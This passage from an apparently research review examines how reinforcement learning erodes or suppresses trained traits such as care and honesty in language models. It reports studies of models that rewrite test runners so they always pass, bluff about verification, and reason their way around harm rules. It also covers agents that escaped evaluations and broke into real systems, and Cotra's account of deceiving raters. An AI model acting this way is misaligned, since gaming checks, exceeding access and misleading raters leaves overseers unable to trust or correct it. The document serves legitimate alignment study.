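Adding questions about the constitution to the programming tasks didn't reduce the cheating, even though the answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in training and some of the questions were about gaming a metric. The model could evidently earn reward for supporting the rule in conversation and for breaking it in code. The formula predicts this for a model that can distinguish the two kinds of task.

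### Motivated reasoning as a form of erosion

By the end of the training on harmful requests, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers were preceded by reasoning about why the models' rules didn't apply. The figure was 34% for the original model after the same training. One model's reasoning was that it could help because the item was "just a small weapon". Another model's reasoning was that the rule against serious harm didn't cover a question about using stolen credit cards, because nobody would be physically hurt.

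The character-trained models retained their rules but produced reasoning that justified breaking them. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model.

Outcome reward could explain this. The graders saw only the final answers, but the training also reinforced the reasoning that led to them. Character training had taught the models to consult their rules before answering. If a model then refused, it got little or no reward, but if it found an exception, it could get a lot. Training could therefore keep the habit of consulting the rules and change only the conclusion. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results are close to what Pachocki warned about.

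The researchers tried reminding the models of their rules, either by putting the constitution in the instructions or by making the model begin its reasoning by checking the request against it. These reminders lowered the rate of harmful answers in nearly every run but left most of the damage. If the models had merely lost track of their rules, the reminders should have helped more.

Other studies have found similar behaviour. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Howe and Carroll (2025) found motivated reasoning when a constitution in the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. Colognese and Ward (2026) gave some models a character that disapproved of cheating, then rewarded them for cheating. The models that learned to cheat anyway showed more motivated reasoning than models with other characters.

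Li and colleagues had found that explaining the reasons for rules made models less likely to reinterpret them, so Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions to see whether explanations would protect a rule. One stated the rules without reasons, another said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on each of the three argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often. This counts against relying on explanations when reward favors breaking a rule. However, national loyalty is an odd reason for not hurting people, and a constitution that appealed to concern for the victims might have done better.

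Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts what may be a real case. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Khursheed and colleagues write that one of the models kept attacking real targets by arguing that they were simulated. The model had been given a reason to believe this, so the case is less clear than one in which a model invents its own excuse. It also does not show that reinforcement learning taught the model to argue this way.

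### What survived and what eroded

Much of the installed character lasted outside the behaviour that earned reward. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it used words like "grateful". After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more often under pressure, but the character-trained models barely changed. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training, although it fell to 46% in one run.

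Some of the damage spread to the models' behavior as office agents. The researchers gave them opportunities to do harm, such as by leaking confidential documents, and every model took harmful actions more often after the training on harmful requests. The rate of harmful actions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower after a control run without the rewarded harmful requests, so most of the increase probably came from rewarding harm.

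Two control experiments are more relevant to fading than to conflict. In the first, the researchers trained two character-trained models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks whose tests the models couldn't edit. These tasks weren't designed to reward breaking the constitution.

| Behaviour | Rules assigned by the constitution: before, after | Rules derived from loyalty to America: before, after |
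|---|---|---|
| Chose the American company | almost always, 59.5% | almost always, 77.0% |
| Lied under pressure | 18.6%, 25.2% | 18.2%, 22.7% |
| Took harmful actions as an office agent | 9.6%, 7.0% | 3.7%, 3.0% |

The preference for American companies has no obvious connection to fixing bugs, yet it weakened substantially within 50 steps. Lying also increased in both models. This is some of the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can wear away an installed trait that it doesn't penalise. But there was only one run per model. The loss was also selective, since the willingness to do harm didn't increase.

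It isn't clear why the American preference was more fragile than the cheese preference. Taking sides between companies conflicts with the neutrality that the original model had learned, so the model may have reverted easily once nothing rewarded the new habit. Preferring a few cheeses conflicts less with what the model had learned. If this explanation is right, a trait that fits the rest of a model's character should last longer than one that developers have added in conflict with it. Ordinary care for people would probably be one of the traits that fit.

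In the other control, the researchers replaced the harmful requests phrased as mathematics in the training with harmless prompts. The rate of harmful answers to requests of the removed kind still rose from about 1% to roughly 8%, the original model's rate. The training still rewarded full answers to borderline requests, some of them phrased as mathematics, so it was not entirely unrelated to harm. But protection can evidently weaken modestly without any reward for answering seriously harmful requests.

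The study has important limits. Khursheed and colleagues used one model with 20 billion parameters, trained only a small add-on to it, and ran the character training once for each constitution. They also made the conflict unusually strong, since half of the prompts used the mathematical form and every programming environment allowed cheating. Like most such studies, theirs measured a character that researchers had trained into the model rather than care learned from human text.

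### Conflicts that arise by accident

A commercial training run is more likely to include a minority of tasks that happen to reward a breach. Shen (2026) studied this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, using Qwen3.5-4B in simulated workflows. In one workflow, the model completes jobs partly by calling an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of calls. Extra calls get more real work done, so the reward correctly measures productivity but still favours exceeding the limit, even though the model could finish the required work within it.

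When a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, the model's rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% after 128 updates. The model also began committing violations on some tasks where the researcher had seen none before training. This result supports Baines and colleagues' finding that a small share of conflicting examples can overturn a motive, and extends it from imitation to reinforcement learning.

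In a different workflow, the model had to repair software and publish a report showing that the software passed its checks. After the model was trained on the reported score, that score approached its maximum while the software got worse. Outcome reward thus encouraged cheating on the measurement as well as a different fault, breaking a rule to do more genuine work.

Shen also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. To remove the incentive to break the rule, the penalty has to be larger than the reward gained by breaking it. If the best attempt that follows the rule scores 0.6 and the best attempt that breaks it scores 0.9, the penalty has to be more than 0.3. With Shen's penalty of 1, models improved at their tasks and followed the rules more often, but models that had already learned to break the rules were only partly repaired.

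Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. On 32 unfamiliar workflows whose requirements changed along the way, models trained with the penalty finished the work without breaking a rule 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for models trained on the task reward alone. Both groups completed all of the work, so keeping a rule need not make a model less useful. But this method requires a program that can detect every relevant violation, and a program that detects a lack of consideration would be much harder to write.

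### When honesty pays

The same reward scheme can also make a model more or less honest, depending on how skilful the model is. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. A claim that the program is correct is harder to verify, because tests can miss bugs. The model receives a reward of *b* for making that claim, without any check, and *r* for giving an input that reveals a bug.

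Suppose the program does have a bug, and the model finds a working example with probability *p* when it tries. The difference in expected reward between trying and bluffing is

$$\delta = p\,r - b$$

so honesty should grow when $pr/b > 1$ and collapse when $pr/b < 1$. One of the code models in the study found working examples 73.5% of the time. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff always earns 0.8, so training favours bluffing. If *b* is 0.7, it favours honesty. In this simple comparison, a change of a few hundredths in the reward decides which disposition survives.

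But *p* can rise during training. If the model's success rate in the example improves from 73.5% to 85%, honesty becomes the better choice even at *b* = 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to become good enough at finding bugs before bluffing replaces its attempts. To test this, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

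Most of these comparisons used logic puzzles as a stand-in for code. At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest, then recovered to give honest verdicts on 68–85% of the relevant puzzles. Every run with the lottery collapsed. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the runs with the checker ended at 20–47% and those with the lottery at 0–0.2%. Across logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run that started above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse.

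The simple comparison leaves out the programs that are correct. Rewarding the verdict "correct" on those programs makes the model more likely to give it on all programs, a case of interference between tasks. Models trained just above the threshold therefore became less honest at first and recovered later, with the code models losing almost all their honesty before recovering. A larger reward for an honest verdict doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful, because too large a reward for finding bugs can make it reject correct programs. At a ratio of 3, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

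The order of training also affected honesty. On the harder puzzles, models that first trained with a more generous reward for honest attempts, and then moved to the ratio of 0.92, stayed at least 67% honest. Models that trained at 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. The first group had become more skilful under the generous reward, so honesty earned them more reward than dishonesty by the time they moved to 0.92.

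These models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and honesty here means giving the right verdict on one kind of question. The idea may still apply to care. Checking how a change will affect customers could reduce a clumsy model's reward overall but help a skilful model avoid mistakes. The habit would then lower reward early in training and raise it later, if it lasted that long.

### How far the damage spreads

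A model that learns to cheat at code might behave the same everywhere else, or it might behave worse in general. *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, by Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, gives evidence that a narrow reward can affect other behaviour. They trained a model to maximise its own score in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The model learned to defect against a cooperative opponent.

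The choice of opponent probably determined this. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move, constant defection earns 14 and constant cooperation still earns 30. Reward in the same game can therefore push a model toward selfishness or cooperation, depending on the opponent.

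Jiao and colleagues then tested the model on dividing money with someone who had no say, on choosing between outcomes for itself and another person, and on a questionnaire about narcissism. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before. The first two tests are about dividing payoffs, so they don't show that the model would treat a user less kindly in conversation. But none of the three tests was the game it had trained on, and the shift in concern for others bears more directly on care than most results on reward hacking do.

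In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a more dramatic spread, the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code. Those models learned by imitating bad code rather than discovering it through reward, so the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning has the same effect. Betley and colleagues also say that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved.

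In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model in programming environments from Anthropic's actual training. They told the model about ways to cheat, either through extra documents or in the prompt. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to be aligned. A fault in how the tasks were graded seems to have damaged much of the model's character.

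Other researchers who repeated the experiment on open models found much less misalignment. The Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models reliably learned to cheat but didn't reliably become misaligned in other ways. The highest average misalignment scores were only about 4–12%, and they varied greatly between runs.

The team that built the programming environments used by Khursheed and colleagues found almost no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and a 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model with reward alone and never told them in advance how to cheat. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, especially programming environments with an obvious score, but they showed essentially no new malice or sabotage elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues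 likewise found severe emergent misalignment in at most 0.5% of answers after every kind of training.

Kimi K2.5 and the larger gpt-oss model did become broadly misaligned when they imitated insecure code, so they aren't immune. The difference may instead come from how the models learned to cheat. A model that has read about reward hacking as a kind of misconduct might treat its own cheating as evidence about its character, while a model that finds many separate tricks might learn only the tricks. Anthropic's environments were also probably more realistic. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment even when they described the hacks only in the prompt, so extra documents about reward hacking can't be necessary. Unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward have reportedly failed as well, so the published results may make it look more common than it is.

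MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to reduce the spread: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission no longer implies a dishonest character. This fits the persona selection model, as does the earlier finding that openly asking for insecure code prevented broad misalignment.

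The team that trained Kimi K2.5 tested whether a strict prohibition would cause the spread that permission seems to prevent. They added prompts that called reward hacking evil and forbade it absolutely. Cheating fell for a while, then returned because it still earned reward, but the models became no worse in other respects. The models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts, which suggests that they had learned to ignore it and that breaking it may therefore have taught them little about their own character.

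The permission also seems to work only if it is present while the model is learning to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues mention work by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which documents describing reward hacking as acceptable failed to prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. Inoculation prompting also limits the damage without improving the rewarded conduct itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating. In one of its two environments, Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other it earned part of its reward for flattering users in medical conversations. The best methods matched the performance of models trained where cheating was impossible.

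How far the damage spreads matters as much for a model's care for people as how fast it happens. A model that learns only tricks from reward could cheat at programming and still treat people well, but if reward changes the character behind the tricks, a fault in a few coding environments could make the model less kind to someone asking for medical advice. The evidence from open models favours the narrower effect, but the Anthropic experiment came closest to commercial training conditions, so the broader effect remains a serious possibility.

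### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what such partial erosion may look like in a frontier model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to find and exploit weaknesses in isolated pieces of software. Instead, they got onto the internet and broke into other systems, mainly to look for answers. An earlier training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code, and these attempts had become more common during the run. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

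The tasks also gave the agents little reason to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that rarely gives up and can't succeed honestly has a strong incentive to look for another way, especially if earlier training has rewarded doing so.

Yet the agents still followed the rule against manipulating people, which Pachocki mentions. One agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset and asked the others for their consent, but another rejected the plan as social engineering. A few agents refused to take part in the break-in because they considered it unethical.

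Training may have left the rule against manipulation intact because following or breaking it made little difference to reward. Programming and security tasks offer many chances to search for hidden files but few to deceive a person. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published how often each kind of conduct earned reward in training. If it is right, the rule could weaken in later models that train on tasks involving more people.

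Agents abandoned other scruples without further training. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

The setting also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A model that has learned to cheat through reward can therefore behave much better in the conditions its developers prepared it for and still be dangerous in others.

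## Is a lost trait deleted or only suppressed?

When a model stops showing concern for people, training may have destroyed what the network learned about acting kindly, or it may have left that learning in place and stopped the model from using it. The two cases look the same in ordinary use, so researchers distinguish them by how easily they can bring the trait back. A trait is suppressed if it returns with a different prompt, a direct change to the network's internal activity, or much less training than a model would need to learn it for the first time. If none of these brings it back, training has probably removed it.

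### What each test can show

Prompting is the easiest test. Suppose the model that fixes billing bugs no longer considers the overcharged customers, but does so again when its instructions mention that customers pay these bills. The habit was evidently still available. But a pretrained network can play a hospice nurse on request, so if a prompt describes a caring character, a caring response shows only that the network can simulate one. A response to a prompt that changes the setting without describing the trait is better evidence. If prompting doesn't bring the trait back, the trait may still be only suppressed. Reminders of its constitution didn't restore gpt-oss-20b's refusals, but a stronger intervention might have.

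Steering changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that distinguishes kind text from unkind text and adds it at every token, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. But steering can also produce behaviour that a model never showed, as when OpenAI researchers used it to make an ordinary GPT-4o malicious. So when steering brings out a trait, it shows that the network represents the trait, but not that the model was ever disposed to act on it.

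Retraining comes closest to the definition, provided there is a control. If a model needs $n_{\text{again}}$ training steps to relearn a trait, and a similar model that never had the trait needs $n_{\text{new}}$, the saving is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{again}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Capable models pick up many simple habits from a few hundred examples, so quick relearning may reflect general ability rather than a trait that survived. Comparison with a model that never had the trait would help, but isn't practical for care inherited from pretraining. A researcher could instead measure how fast the same model learns an unfamiliar trait of similar difficulty, although it's hard to say which traits are as difficult to learn as care.

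### Early evidence that training leaves abilities in place

The idea that later training adds only a thin layer comes partly from experiments on very small models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a network to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the network could keep counting a and add one.

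Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed the network's ability to count a rather than deleted it. The network stopped giving correct counts for a, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning added a wrapper. These results came from fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the original ability more.

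They also trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then trained them to stop including twists. Finally, they retrained the models to write twists and compared them with a control whose pretraining had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the method that suppressed twists most.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
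|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second model reached 44% in about a tenth of the steps that the control needed. But the control also improved quickly, gaining 19 points in the first 30 steps, compared with 44 and 32 points for the other two models. Roughly half of the fast relearning therefore did not depend on memory of twists. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the samples were small.

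In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how preference tuning reduces abusive language in GPT-2 medium, a model trained on ordinary text. They tuned it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

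Training had bypassed the toxic behaviour without erasing it. The parts of the network that promoted abusive words had barely changed, but small adjustments throughout the earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they triggered those parts less often. When the researchers multiplied seven of those parts' trigger vectors by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

This explanation was too simple. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They set the most toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5–24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer, although about half of those neurons moved toward toxicity. The weights still changed very little, so the result supports suppression,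 but a developer may not be able to restore a trait by changing a few neurons.

### Whether models spring back toward pretraining

If training suppresses traits without removing them, they might return by themselves once the pressure stops. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a kind of elasticity. They treat a model as a compressed record of all its training data and derive a rule that resembles the behaviour of connected springs. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

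$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\times \Delta D_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_i$ is the change in the model's divergence from it. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment training used 1 billion, the same disturbance should change the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models first trained on more examples lost the effects of that training faster, and the decline later slowed. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

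If this applied to care, it would be encouraging, because habits from pretraining should outlast anything a shorter later stage adds. But the derivation treats all the data as learned together, whereas developers train in stages and the latest stage takes precedence. The second round of training also taught the opposite behaviour directly, so a fast decline could be ordinary learning. All these tests used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues found no such return when they trained their finished models further on harmless text.

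### How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning might be especially likely to suppress traits without removing them, because it appears to leave most of a network's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with several algorithms, including preference tuning. Typically, 70–95% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6–15% after imitation training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

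They attribute the difference mainly to the text the model trains on. Imitating a model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty had little effect. This fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own fresh attempts causes less forgetting.

These percentages understate how much the weights change. Models usually store each weight with about three significant digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight is lost in rounding, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, which takes about 80 steps in the same direction at 0.000001 per step. The training program adds up these small changes in a more precise copy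 of the weights. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), nearly every weight in that copy can change while about 99% of the stored weights stay the same from one update to the next. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) finds that the percentage also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the comparison with a measure suited to this format. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged. The lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from long training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. So in these long runs, the kind that matter most here, more than 60% of the stored weights changed.

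The location of the changes may be more informative. Each weight matrix has a few principal directions, along which it affects the activations most strongly. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids these directions, while imitation changes them. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. This pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the weights without changing the model's outputs, so it seems to come from the structure that pretraining gave the weights.

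A later analysis supports the same conclusion. *ISO* (2026) measured the relative strengths of the directions in a model's weight matrices after more than 3,000 reinforcement learning updates. These strengths had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than in a comparable case of imitation training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that most of the gain in reasoning came from a single direction of change in each matrix, which worked like a switch for abilities the model already had.

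This evidence makes it unlikely that a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning erase what a network knows about kindness, but it gives much less reason to think the model stays kind. Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's toxicity while barely changing its weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. We would expect small weight changes if a trait were suppressed, and none of these studies of weights tracked a trait such as care.

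### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment offers a more direct test, because a considerate model becomes malicious and researchers can try to bring the old behaviour back. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They broke the model's activations into 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They then looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o had learned to give bad advice, and steered the model with the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.

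The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several other strong features represented sarcasm. Characters from pretraining had apparently replaced the good behaviour, and researchers could weaken them.

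Retraining also worked on a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned by imitating 6,000 examples of insecure code. After training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers in the main test were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

There was no control model that had never been well behaved, but the content of the retraining partly makes up for this. Secure code doesn't show how to answer a lonely or frightened user, so if training on it restores decent answers to such users, most of the disposition to give them must still have been in the network. This is probably the best evidence that a good disposition can disappear from a model's behaviour but remain in its network.

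The recovery was incomplete on some measures. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on unrelated examples may suppress the spread of bad behaviour without removing its source. Some other kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the result to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that misalignment training strengthened features for manipulation and deception and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features returned misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour.

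Reward can also bring out a bad character. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice about health, law or car repair. The model became misaligned in other areas too, and one version referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number and can't specify a character, so the researchers suggest that training drew on one the model already had.

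However, they demonstrated the quick reversal on the model trained to imitate insecure code, not on the models trained by reward. Training on those 6,000 examples was also very brief compared with a commercial reinforcement learning run. The result therefore doesn't show that 120 examples could undo months of training in which consideration for people repeatedly lowered the reward.

Misalignment might also damage the network's ability to tell characters apart, which would leave less to recover. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in character the way the base model does. If the assistant still turned harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, training would only have selected a different character. If keeping the characters distinct also kept the assistant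 from turning harmful, damage to that ability would be the more likely cause of the misalignment.

### Why carried-over features are weaker evidence than they look

Base models and their post-trained versions seem to represent the same concepts, which is a broader argument that lost traits survive. Marks and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained one. They also describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in pretraining text show those traits. Adding these features to the assistant's activations causes the same behaviour in the assistant.

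But a sparse autoencoder can describe activations only with the features it has learned, so one trained on a base model lacks any feature that appears later. The new feature would show up as a combination of old ones or as a small error in the description, and a researcher who looks only at the list of features would miss it. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining, so their method was likely to find inherited features. They say longer training may require tools that learn features from the base model and the later model together.

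A small error can still be important. In the study of reasoning gains, the direction responsible for most of the improvement did not account for most of the weight change. Similarly, a new mechanism for pursuing reward could make up a tiny part of a network's activity and still determine what the model does.

Even a perfect inventory of a model's features wouldn't show whether it still cares, because a model can keep the concept of kindness and lose the disposition to be kind. Whether it still has that disposition depends on what activates the kindness feature and what the model then does.

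### Whether a latent trait is worth anything

If a developer notices that a model has become callous and the old trait is recoverable, a small amount of retraining may be enough to restore it. The restored trait will probably generalise better than a new rule, because it draws on what the network has already learned about people.

However, reward alone can't easily restore a trait that has almost vanished from the model's attempts. In the earlier calculation with a weak KL penalty, the trait's frequency reached 4 in 100 million, so a developer would have to sample about 25 million attempts to expect to see it once. Training the model to imitate written examples of the trait, or steering the model toward it during the attempts, avoids this problem.

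Recovery may not last either. Further reinforcement learning will suppress the trait again if the same tasks still penalise spending time on people's interests. Retraining on the wrong data could also make a model pleasant in conversation without removing the habit that caused the trouble, as happened with the insecure code.

The evidence that suppressed kindness could return applies equally to cruelty. If training rarely erases anything, a kind assistant still has the dispositions it learned from the fraudsters and villains in its pretraining text. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model that had learned to cheat at coding scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than before.

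A model's kindness doesn't help the people affected by its decisions if the model never acts on it. Christiano argues that slight care might lead a powerful AI to spare humanity, but this requires the care to influence what the AI chooses. Suppressed care could help only if something reactivated it in time, and an AI that powerful might not let anyone retrain it.

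## Does reward from people sustain care or produce approval-seeking?

A program that runs unit tests gives a model no reason to think about the people its code affects. But in much of an assistant's training, the model answers people's questions and the reward comes from paid raters or users, often through a reward model.

Training on reward from people might keep care in use. A model that notices a user is frightened, or has misread a diagnosis, will probably give a better answer and get a higher rating. Care would then have a positive δ and would be very unlikely to fade from disuse. But training might instead replace care with approval-seeking, where the model acts to get a good rating rather than to benefit the person. Care and approval-seeking lead to the same answer in most conversations, so a developer could easily mistake one for the other.

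Reward from people could sustain care and produce approval-seeking in the same training run. Suppose considerate answers score 0.01 higher on average than indifferent ones, and answers aimed at the rating score 0.015 higher. Training would then favour considerate answers over indifferent ones, but it would favour answers aimed at the rating most.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known argument that reward from people produces approval-seeking in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgment. Alex becomes capable enough to do scientific research. It understands that it is in training, and it knows its raters' psychology well.

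Raters reward what looks good to them, which is usually what is good. But they sometimes hold false beliefs, overvalue quick fixes, underrate rare disasters and overlook small harms spread over many people. Alex, the hypothetical AI in Cotra's argument, might make a supply chain more efficient day to day, which managers notice, but more likely to fail in a rare shortage. In such cases, raters give more reward to the answer that looks best than to the one that is best. The strategy with the highest reward is therefore to behave well wherever raters would notice and to mislead them where that earns more. Cotra calls this "playing the training game."

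She doesn't think the obvious remedies remove the incentive. More thoughtful raters, tests designed to elicit lies, and penalties for detected lies all change which deceptions earn reward. Even if no deception earned more reward than honesty, an honest model would only match one playing the training game, which can also be honest whenever honesty scores best.

The argument applies to care. Early in training, when helpfulness raises its reward, Alex might come to want to help people. Later, acting openly on that wish would lose reward whenever the raters were mistaken, so training would push Alex to drop the wish or stop acting on it. The wish could survive if Alex pursued ratings as ruthlessly as a model that cared only about reward. But many other goals would then produce the same behaviour, and training would not favour the wish to help over any of them.

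This argument assumes that training gets close to the strategy with the highest reward, but a real run might stop well short of it, especially with a strong KL penalty. It also assumes that the model reads people well. A clumsy flatterer misjudges what raters want and sometimes gets caught, so plain helpfulness may earn more reward at first. Bottman and Oblomkov found that growing skill could make honesty advantageous. With human raters, it could instead remove that advantage.

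### What a rare conflict could do

Conflicts between what looks good and what is good may be uncommon, but the δ/β formula suggests that they can still matter. Suppose they occur in 1% of episodes, and that approval-seeking earns 0.5 more than care in those episodes and the same in all others. Care then has an average disadvantage of

$$\delta = 0.99\times 0 + 0.01\times(-0.5) = -0.005$$

If care starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then at β = 0.01 the odds become 9 × e^(−0.5), or about 5.5 to 1, and care falls to about 85%. At β = 0.001 they become 9 × e^(−5), or about 0.06 to 1, and care falls to about 6%.

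This calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish episodes with a conflict from ordinary ones. If it can, δ is 0 in ordinary episodes and −0.5 in those with a conflict.

| β | Care overall, conflicts not recognised | Care in conflicts, if recognised | Care overall, if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 6% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 85% | almost 0% | 89.1% |
| 0.001 | 6% | almost 0% | 89.1% |

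A model that recognises the conflicts seems almost unchanged in a random sample of conversations, but it has nearly stopped showing care when doing so would lower its rating. A stronger penalty doesn't help much, since even at β = 0.1 the model shows care in only 6% of the conflicts.

### What training on approval has done so far

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that the leading assistants of the time were widely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. People and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Cotra's premise that the higher-rated answer is not always the true one therefore already held in ordinary preference data.

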